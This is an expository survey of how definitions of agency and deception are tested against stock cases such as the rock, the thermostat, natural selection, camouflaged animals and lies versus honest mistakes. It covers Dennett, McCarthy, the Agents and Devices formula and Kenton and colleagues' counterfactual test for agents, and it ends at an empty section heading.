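# Canonical test cases for definitions of agency and deception

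## How an example can test a definition

Agency is, roughly, the capacity of a system to steer outcomes towards a goal. Deception is, roughly, causing someone to believe something false, other than by accident. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many stricter definitions of both, and they tend to test them on the same few examples: a rock, a thermostat, evolution by natural selection, a camouflaged animal, and a lie contrasted with an honest mistake. Examples used this way are test cases. Applying a definition to a test case gives a verdict on whether the case falls under the concept. People who know the word can also reach a verdict by thinking about the case. If a definition's verdict differs from the one nearly everybody reaches, that counts against the definition.

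AI researchers have a practical use for definitions of agency and deception. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) want to find out which systems pursue goals, because a system that pursues a goal competently may behave badly in situations its designers did not foresee, and may seek resources or its own survival as a means to the goal. Researchers also need to distinguish a system that lies from one that is mistaken, because giving a system better information can correct its mistakes but won't stop it from lying.

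### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers usually understand a definition as a list of conditions. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it. The list is sufficient if everything that meets all the conditions falls under the concept. In a full definition, every condition is necessary and the list is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of the traditional definition of a Cockney, which says that Cockneys are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. Under this definition, being born within earshot of the bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

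In symbols, a definition of a concept C by conditions D₁ to Dₙ has this form:

for every x, C(x) if and only if D₁(x) and D₂(x) and … and Dₙ(x).

A counterexample to the "if and only if" shows that the definition is too broad if it meets every condition but is not a C, or too narrow if it is a C but fails a condition. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) uses the statistical terms for these errors, false positive and false negative. One of its examples starts from the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." This is too narrow because poker is still a game when a stressed professional plays it without having fun. It is also too broad because people sunbathe for fun, and sunbathing is not a game.

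If a definition is too narrow, one of its conditions is not necessary and needs to be dropped or loosened. If it is too broad, its conditions are not jointly sufficient and it needs another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sorts the objections to the traditional four-condition definition of lying into these two groups.

A famous counterexample to a definition appears in the opening book of Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus, a rich old merchant, says he values his money mainly because it keeps him from cheating people or dying in debt. Socrates draws from this the definition that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then supposes that a friend lends you weapons while in his right mind, goes mad, and asks for them back. Returning the weapons would be paying back what you received, but Cephalus agrees that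 it would not be just, so the definition is too broad.

McAleer gives the argument in *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue. If the definition is right, then returning the weapons is just; returning them is not just; therefore the definition is not right. Any argument of this form is valid, so its soundness depends on the two premises. The second is the stronger because, as McAleer observes, most people are surer of particular moral judgments than of general principles. The whole method assumes this. Where the assumption is false, a conflict between a definition and a judgment about a case shows only that one of them is wrong.

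Philosophers generally want a definition to hold in possible cases as well as actual ones, so the example of someone who lends Socrates a weapon and then goes mad can test a definition even if it never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) treats fitting actual cases and fitting possible cases as two separate grades of success. The stock cases for agency and deception are unusual in that they actually occur. Rocks and thermostats exist, and people make honest mistakes every day. So a definition that gets one of these wrong fails even the lower grade, which covers only actual cases.

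No example can count against the definition of an invented word, because its inventor can make it mean anything. What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication falls between inventing a meaning and reporting one. It keeps the central uses of a word and decides the rest for convenience. One example is the ordered pair in set theory. Mathematicians define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}} because this guarantees the one property they need: ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which mathematicians accept even though it is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair.

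Definitions of agency in AI research are often closer to explications than to dictionary definitions. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, pick out the central feature of agency "for our purposes". A definition of that kind can be acceptable even if it classifies some cases oddly. But it should still fit the central uses of "agent", since an author who ignored all of them would have no reason to keep the word.

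### Clear cases and borderline cases

A clear case is one that nearly everyone judges the same way before applying any theory. Drucker and Mahowald had five people with philosophical training, themselves included, judge the poker player example, and all five accepted it as a counterexample, so it is a clear case. A borderline case is one on which informed people disagree or hesitate. For example, the five disagreed about whether a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again," is a counterexample to a definition of accusing as, roughly, "to say someone did something wrong". Three thought the example refuted the definition, one thought it was an accusation that the definition covered correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

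Further inquiry can settle only some borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. Nobody can tell by eye, but a calculation from his height and weight may settle it. No inquiry can settle whether a surgeon who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. One can declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but according to the entry, this changes the subject to something that merely sounds like decapitation.

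Only a clear case can refute a definition, because a borderline case has no agreed verdict for the definition to contradict. A theorist can either decide a borderline case or leave it open. Deciding it is legitimate as long as nobody presents the decision as a discovery. People can then judge the new, sharper meaning by how simple it is, how much existing usage it preserves, and how useful it is. When one side treats a borderline case as a clear one, an apparent refutation is only a disagreement about where to draw the line.

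### The five stock cases

The rock and the thermostat came into this literature largely through the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, credit him with the puzzle of how to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. *Agents and Devices* (2018) also takes its examples of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from him. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still uses the thermostat, checking it against a list of the features of an agent. The camouflaged animal comes from the biology of deception, and the lie and the honest mistake come from the philosophy of language and ethics.

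| Test case | Usual verdict | How firm | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Not an agent | Very firm | Counting a thing as an agent because somebody can describe its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal |
| Thermostat | Not an agent, or only just one | Weak; a borderline case | Treating any device that holds something steady as if it chose to; more often, it shows where a definition draws its line |
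| Evolution by natural selection | Not an agent, though its products look designed | Fairly firm, less so than for the rock | Inferring a goal in the process from the look of purpose in the product |
| Camouflaged animal | Deceptive | Firm among biologists, weaker among philosophers of human deception | Demanding thoughts or intentions that the animal does not have |
| Lie against honest mistake | The lie is deceptive; the mistake is not | Firm, with a few dissenters about the mistake | Counting every cause of a false belief as deception |

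A rock is a useful test case because it is harder to exclude from a definition of agency than it seems. Abel and colleagues point out that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or even with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A definition that requires only that behaviour fit some goal will therefore count every rock as an agent.

People disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent even when they agree about how it works. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, expect that most people would not call it a true agent, but note that some accounts would, at least if it were sufficiently complex. Kenton and colleagues list it as borderline. Part of the disagreement may arise because "thermostat" covers both a plain on/off switch and a modern controller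 that predicts the temperature. But the doubt remains even for the plain switch, whose workings are fully known. The thermostat is therefore more like the two-headed man than like the boy, and a definition should not lose much credit for classifying it either way.

Evolution is on the list because it produces adaptations, which seem to have a purpose in the way that intentional behaviour does (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017, *Deception*). An eye, for example, looks like the work of somebody who wanted an animal to see. Most people would say that nobody wanted anything, and that natural selection is a process in which some variants leave more offspring than others. They are probably less sure of this than they are that a rock is not an agent, if only because it takes some biology to see why it is true.

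A careless definition might wrongly count a rock, a thermostat or natural selection as an agent. These three cases are therefore good at exposing definitions that are too broad, but nearly useless against definitions that are too narrow. A definition that counted nothing as an agent would pass all three. It would fail on the human being, whom Kenton and colleagues call perhaps the most prototypical agent, but writers seldom list this case because hardly any definition fails it.

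The deception cases are better balanced, because they can show that a definition is too narrow or too broad. Artiga and Paternotte count mimics among the clear cases of deception, such as the sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse that looks like seaweed. A definition that excludes the sea dragon may be too narrow. The honest mistake tests whether a definition is too broad. Suppose someone misreads a timetable and tells a friend that the last train leaves at midnight, when it leaves at eleven. A liar could tell the friend the same thing with the same result, a false belief and a missed train. The two cases differ only in the speaker, so a definition based only on the statement and its effect cannot separate them.

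### Four responses to a bad verdict

When a definition seems to give the wrong verdict on an example, its defender may first ask whether the verdict really follows from the definition, since critics sometimes misapply definitions. If it does follow, the remaining options are to reject the definition, repair it, accept the unwelcome verdict, or say that the concept should be split.

Cephalus concedes the point about the weapons and rejects the definition. Rejecting a definition is the right response when the case is clear and no small change to it would help.

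His son Polemarchus takes over the argument and defines justice as doing good to friends and harm to enemies, where a friend is someone who seems good. Socrates replies that people misjudge one another, so this definition will often make it just to help the bad and injure the good. Polemarchus tries to repair the definition by requiring that a friend both seem good and be good. This deals with the counterexample but does not save the definition, because Socrates goes on to argue that a just person would not harm anybody.

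Some repairs hardly improve a definition. When Drucker and Mahowald had language models repair definitions, they told the models not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial, or merely list exceptions. Listing exceptions is the most tempting of these. "Justice is paying back what you owe, except weapons to madmen" avoids Socrates' counterexample but explains nothing. One can also weaken a definition so that it holds only for the most part, as Aristotle thought moral truths do. A single counterexample then no longer refutes it, so its defender has to say what would.

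The defender may instead keep the definition and accept what it implies about the example, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Cephalus could have insisted that returning the weapons is just. That would have been a poor choice, but the move is sometimes reasonable. Zoologists made it when they decided that whales are not fish, although sailors had called them fish. The argument for it is that our intuitive judgment about an example can be wrong. *What Good are Counterexamples?* applies this to knowledge. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers deny that this person knows the time, although the belief is true and well supported. The paper grants that we have a strong intuition against calling such cases knowledge, but holds that they may be knowledge anyway. A considered belief can differ from an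 intuition, and a simple theory that does well everywhere else may be a reason to overrule the intuition.

The firmer the verdict on an example, the stronger the objection to a definition that contradicts it. Counting a thermostat as an agent is only a minor objection to a definition, but counting a rock as one is nearly enough to reject it, since it is hard to see what the word would then be for. Artiga and Paternotte state the general rule in their Extensional Condition. They prefer definitions that agree with science and common sense about what is deceptive, and they expect a theorist who leaves out agreed examples to give a reason and show some theoretical benefit.

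When two sides disagree about whether a word applies to an example, they may both be right because they are using the word in different senses. Splitting gives each sense its own definition. A forty-year-old is still her parents' child but is not a child in the sense of a young person, so no single definition of "child" should try to give both answers. Many philosophers draw a similar distinction for deception. They reserve "deceive" for causing a false belief on purpose and use "mislead" for causing one whether on purpose or not. Under these definitions, someone who misreads a timetable and passes the mistake on to a friend has misled the friend but not deceived them.

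Splitting a concept in two can end a dispute that was only about a word, but it can also hide a real one. Artiga and Paternotte say that most people who study human deception have given up on a common theory that would also cover animals. They resist this, partly because of monkeys that give false alarm calls and get the food while the others are distracted. It may be hard to tell whether such a monkey intends to deceive, and a theorist with two separate concepts of deception has to settle that question before knowing which one applies.

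## The stone and the thermostat: agency relative to an observer

The thermostat entered the literature on agency through a dispute about belief. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) claimed that even a simple thermostat has beliefs. McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", expected engineers to need words like "believes" and "wants" to describe the machines they would build. Some philosophers thought such words were literally false of a thermostat, while others thought they were true in a thin sense. Researchers who define agency have inherited this disagreement.

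### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's objection

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or about right, and only one goal, that the room should be about right. He wrote that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat.

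He listed criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs ascribed to a machine, rather than defining belief by necessary and sufficient conditions. The beliefs should be consistent, they should change sensibly as new information comes in, and the machine should mostly do what, according to its beliefs, will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well and one contains the other, the smaller one is better. By this last criterion, we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything, because we need none to explain it.

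The thermostat only just passes. McCarthy conceded that anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and that he was making the claim partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he saw some benefit in talking this way. Thermostats measure and represent temperature in many different ways, and the three beliefs fit all of them, whereas a description of the mechanism fits only one design. Talk of beliefs also helped him look for faults. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither thermostat was wrong. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

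Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quoted McCarthy's claim as a sign that something had gone wrong in AI. Searle, a philosopher, was attacking the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He granted that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he thought they were speaking metaphorically. People make tools for their own purposes, he argued, so they naturally describe the tools as having those purposes. He denied that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense that our spouses and children do. In a later passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy gave him the same three.

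Searle used the thermostat as a counterexample, but McCarthy accepted the implication that Searle thought absurd. Since they disagreed about the case itself, it could not settle their dispute. Searle also had a more general argument, which is harder to dismiss. A science of the mind has to distinguish things that have minds from things that do not, and he held that the difference must lie in the things themselves. If it depended on the observer, an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds without being mistaken. Any definition of agency that refers to an observer has to answer this objection.

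### Dennett's lectern

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, all there is to having beliefs is being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

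The method works on people, most mammals and chess computers. To some extent, it also works on thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, and that one can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning.

Dennett's definition admits so much that he asked whether it excluded anything, and he tested it on the lectern in his lecture room. One can treat the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If successfully predicting its behaviour in this way makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

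Dennett disqualified the lectern because the intentional stance gave him no new predictions. He already knew that the lectern would not move, and he had picked its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the stance lets us make predictions that we could not in practice make any other way. To qualify, then, a system must do something that the stance predicts correctly and that would be hard to predict without it.

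This standard seems to depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer who understands how a thermostat works gains nothing by thinking of it as wanting warmth. Dennett raised this objection to his own view, using an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which Martians can track every particle in a human body. The Martians would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as the engineer does not need it to predict the thermostat, so it seems to follow that we have no beliefs from their point of view.

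Dennett denied that this follows. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares. They could still miss that he might have placed the order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it, and one can describe it only by talking about what the stockbroker wants.

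This is a fair answer to Searle's hurricane example. Meteorologists do not improve their forecasts by asking what a hurricane wants, and anyone who treated people as mindless could not predict most of what they do. But it does not give Searle the intrinsic difference he asked for, because the objective fact is about how well a method of prediction works, not directly about what is inside the system.

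It also settles little about the thermostat, where the pattern is real but very thin. Dennett regarded the thermostat as about the most degenerate case that could still hold anyone's attention. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about its inner states ties them to heat. He then imagined improving it step by step, adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the machine could do and makes it clearer what its inner states are about. Dennett saw no "magic moment" in this series at which the machine begins to represent the world around it.

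Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought there was a principled way to deny that a thermostat has thoughts and wants. Under his "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if the explanation groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one sentence covers all the behaviour, so we have no reason to say that the animal wants food. If an animal instead gets food by many different movements, in response to many different signs, only the food unites the episodes. A thermostat is like the first animal, because it closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below a certain point. Bennett accepted that his condition makes intentionality a matter of degree, but he held that some things have none at all.

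Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that the same concept will seem unifying to one theorist and shorthand for a list of reflexes to another. In his view there are no perfect intentional systems, human or otherwise, only better and worse approximations. McCarthy's remark about the variety of thermostats is also a problem for Bennett. A single thermostat always responds to the same signal with the same movement, but thermostats of different designs use different sensors and switches and have little in common except that they keep rooms near a set temperature. Whether the goal unifies anything therefore depends on whether one wants to explain one thermostat or all of them.

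### A formula for devices and agents

*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg, formalizes the physical and intentional stances but not the design stance. An observer watches a system that receives a series of inputs x and returns a series of outputs y, and compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually does whatever best achieves it.

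The observer begins with all the device descriptions under consideration and gives each one, d, a prior weight w_d, so that the weights add up to 1. Each description assigns some probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device mixture:

M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summing over all device descriptions d.

The agent mixture takes one more step, because a goal does not by itself give probabilities for outputs. The observer represents a goal as a utility function u, which scores what happens. Using a model of the environment, the observer works out which actions are best for u at each moment. The system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. This gives π_u(y | x), the probability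 of the observed outputs if the system has goal u. The agent mixture is then:

M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summing over all goals u.

Finally, the observer gives the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of ½ and applies Bayes' rule. The halves cancel:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

For example, if the agent mixture gives the behaviour a probability of 0.03 and the device mixture gives it 0.01, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

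Simpler descriptions get larger weights. One standard choice gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. A long description can still be preferred to a shorter one, but only if it predicts much better.

The paper applies the idea informally to three examples before any calculations. A falling stone follows a parabola. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that curve and not another. Newtonian physics predicts the curve directly, so the stone is a device.

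For the thermostat, the device description is roughly "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "make sure the temperature is close to the setting". Neither is much simpler than the other, so the formula should give a probability near one half. *Agents and Devices* credits Dennett with the view that the thermostat is the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

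The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program. This network takes a board position and returns a move without looking ahead, so in one respect it is as reactive as a thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at go" is very short. The paper concludes that the network strongly invites the intentional stance. A system can therefore count as an agent under the paper's definition without planning.

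This verdict depends partly on the choice of weights. The program "work out which move is most likely to win, and play it" is a rule from positions to moves, so it is a device description, and it is not much longer than the statement of the goal. It might take an impossibly long time to run, but a weight based only on length ignores running time. With such weights, the agent description can never be ahead by more than a fixed amount. The paper therefore considers weights that also penalise slow programs. But these weights penalise devices for computation that agents can do without penalty, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The size of this penalty will decide close cases like the thermostat, and the formula does not determine what it should be.

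### Paths through a grid

The definition was tested in a small grid world where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts only to which of six kinds of cell is in front of it and which of four moves it made last. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴ possible fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

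Each result is a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the path, so a lower number means a better explanation. If two results differ by D, the odds in favour of the better explanation are e^D to 1. When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, for instance, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
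|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| To a balloon by a slow route, in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The verdicts on the first two paths are unsurprising. Running in circles is easy to describe as a reaction and does not bring the triangle to any balloon. The agent mixture scores 37.48 here, which is worse than pure guessing. Giving each of the four moves a probability of ¼ at every step would score 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7.

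The slow route shows that the probability of being an agent measures how confident an observer should be that a system has a goal, not how much of an agent the system is or how well it pursues that goal. The triangle pursued its balloon inefficiently, yet the odds that it is an agent are about a hundred times higher than on the direct path. *Agents and Devices* attributes the favourable verdict to the difficulty of reaching that balloon.

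For the random path, the probability that the triangle is a device is 0.92, because the device mixture fits the path slightly better than the other mixture does. This doesn't mean that random movement is strongly device-like. Neither mixture explains the path, and guessing would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either. The formula has to divide all the probability between two options, so it will classify even a system that has neither a simple rule nor a goal.

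The short list of goals also affects the results. In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The authors classify it as a device because "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the path so simply. They also remark that one may be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the agent mixture could not use that explanation. A fairer comparison would include that goal and give it a suitable weight.

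An observer can reach opposite, nearly certain verdicts about the same path, depending on which kinds of agent are permitted. In one trial, the triangle seems to head for one balloon but changes course before reaching it and goes to another. The device mixture scores 64.49. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device. If an agent may occasionally change its goal, the agent mixture scores 30.30, and the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

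The paper says it would be informative to find out how far its definition matches human judgements, but it does not test this. The researchers chose the paths with a good idea of what the answers should be. The experiments therefore show that the formula can separate typical examples, but not that it matches people's judgements about less obvious ones. The formula also uses only what a system has done, whereas Kenton and colleagues would want to know what the system would do if its actions had different effects.

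### Are some frames better than others?

Abel and colleagues argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making several choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from an existing definition of agency that requires four properties, and claim that whether a system has each property depends on such a choice.

An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which is part of the person for some purposes and part of the environment for others. Similarly, one could draw the boundary around a thermostat in several places.

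An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. But identifying the source of an action requires a causal model, and whether something counts as an agent may depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues say this is true of their own method for discovering agents.

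The third property is having a goal. Abel and colleagues use the example of a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". They also cite the well-known result that any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome at zero, since no action is then worse than any other. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine what a system's goal is, and some further principle has to exclude the uninteresting candidates.

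Lastly, an agent must adapt its behavior to its inputs. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. If it were always arbitrary, a definition that called the rock an agent could not be wrong, because the rock would be an agent in some acceptable frame.

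A verdict about agency can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether one measures from the carriage or the track, but once that is chosen, the answer is fixed. However, the comparison does not show that some frames are better than others. The carriage and the track are equally good places to measure from, and someone could hold that a frame in which rocks have goals is just as good as one in which they do not.

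The broken thermostat suggests otherwise. Suppose it is stuck, so that it sends the same signal whatever happens. Saying that its goal is to send that signal only restates its behaviour, as the lectern's desire to stay put did. Saying that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees leads to the false prediction that its signal will change when somebody opens a window in winter. A working thermostat's signal does change, so the same goal describes it correctly. Anyone who cares about prediction therefore has a reason to say that the working thermostat has the goal and the broken one does not.

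Abel and colleagues allow for this reply. They suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and they call for research that compares such principles. But if such a principle is defensible, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary. The triangle that changed course shows how the principle could work. Letting agents change goals makes the agent description only slightly more complex, and it makes the observed path far more probable than the single-goal version or the device mixture does, so it is the better frame for that path.

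Some of the other choices are less troubling than they look. A thermostat alone and a thermostat with its boiler are different systems, so there is no contradiction if only one of them is an agent. Abel and colleagues admit that the boundary might seem different in kind from the other three choices, but say their argument does not depend on it alone. Two people who disagree about whether a fixed rule is adaptive can also settle the matter by saying which changes they are counting.

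The verdict still depends on how an observer weighs the simplicity of a device description against the simplicity of a goal. These weights matter a great deal for the thermostat, because its two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same switching. Watching it for longer will not separate them, and a small change in the weights can change the verdict. The weights matter much less for the stone, whose supposed goal explains far less than physics does. The formula by itself does not forbid a language in which the stone's goals are very short to write down, but someone would have to design the language for that purpose. That may be why nearly everyone agrees about stones while informed people still disagree about thermostats.

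### Agency as a matter of degree

Other theorists do set a threshold for agency, and the thermostat doesn't meet it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires five elements, each at least partly present: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and what the paper calls affective-conative inference, which means weighing what matters at the moment in light of the system's commitments. A plain thermostat is not an agent by this standard because, although it senses the temperature, has a target and corrects its errors, it doesn't weigh whether the temperature matters at the moment. The paper makes a similar point about feedback control in general, which explains how a system pursues a target but not how one target comes to matter more than another.

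This verdict does not refute McCarthy or Dennett, because the paper has a different purpose, which is to provide a framework for AI assistants that stay with a person all day and have to decide for themselves when to interrupt. Such assistants must weigh what matters, so a definition that admitted thermostats would be of little use. An engineer looking for a fault in a heating system doesn't need a definition that excludes them. In Abel and colleagues' terms, these are two different frames, and there is a reason for choosing each.

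*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a minimum for agency and treats agency above it as a matter of degree, depending on how fully each element is present. Dennett set no such minimum. He thought a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, but by so much that understanding one gives little help in understanding the other.

A numerical measure does not have to draw a line between agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues have proposed a measure of goal-directedness that scores a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. This avoids the problem of the lectern, because a lectern can only stay where it is. A random guess about its behaviour is already correct, so supposing a goal cannot improve the prediction.

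The thermostat is a better test of a measure of degree than of a yes-or-no definition, which a borderline case cannot refute. Almost everyone would agree that a thermostat is more goal-directed than a stone and less so than a person, so a measure that ordered the three differently would need a good deal of justification.

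## The rock in the pipe: agency as counterfactual adaptation

Suppose a rock falls into a water pipe and happens to be exactly the right size to block it. Kenton and colleagues use this example to argue that a definition of agency should not mistake accidental success for the pursuit of a goal. Someone who judged only by results could credit the rock with the goal of stopping the water, because an agent with that goal could have done no better. This rock is harder to exclude than one that merely rolls downhill, because a slightly smaller rock would have let water through, so the supposed goal seems to explain a surprising fit.

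They contrast the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would probably change its price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. This kind of change is called counterfactual adaptation because the test concerns what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

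### Causes and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues state the test using structural causal models, a standard mathematical way of representing causes and effects. In such a model, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and some random noise, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation. If you push a barometer's needle to "rain", for example, you replace the equation that made the needle depend on air pressure, and the weather stays the same.

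The model also has a second layer, in which each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for a choice is the chooser's policy, and those for the outcomes describe how the world responds to that choice.

The difference between the layers is easier to see with repetition. Suppose a mouse looks for cheese in the same place many times and can learn only between rounds. If an experimenter moves the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse cannot know and will go the wrong way. This change is an intervention on an ordinary variable. Moving the cheese in every round is an intervention on a mechanism, which the mouse can discover and adapt to by changing its habits. The definition requires this second kind of intervention because a system cannot adapt to a change it has no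 way of learning about.

To find out whether one mechanism affects another, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first mechanism and checks whether the second responds. If changing how outcomes come about changes the policy, the experimenter draws an arrow from the outcome's mechanism to the policy. Ordinary arrows run from a choice to its outcomes, so an arrow back to the policy is a sign that the system chooses as it does because of what its choices lead to.

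### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese in two ways: by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

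pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. When the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that learns of the change and wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter can then draw an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's policy.

The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice also reverses if the ice becomes so slippery that p falls below one half. At p = 0.25, a mouse that wants to end up on the right should set off to the left. Smaller changes may not alter the best choice. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so a perfectly rational mouse will still go right. A system's failure to adapt is therefore evidence against agency only if the change was large enough to alter the best choice.

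The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use two further checks to separate goals from means. First, the experimenter cuts the variable off from its own effects. If the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so the position is only a means. The cheese has no further effects in the model, so it passes this check automatically. Second, the experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the mouse landed on a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to adjust its choice to the location of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it remains after the first cut and disappears after the second. Here, the terminal arrow identifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

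The paper proves that this procedure finds every decision and every goal in a system, given five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows, which amounts to assuming that nothing except a decision will pass the test. Given that assumption, the theorem doesn't show that everything that passes should be called an agent, and deciding that still requires looking at cases.

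The paper includes a case that its own procedure gets wrong. A person and a robot work towards exactly the same goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The case violates another of the assumptions, and its authors hope that later work will correct the error.

### Two objections to the compression-based definition

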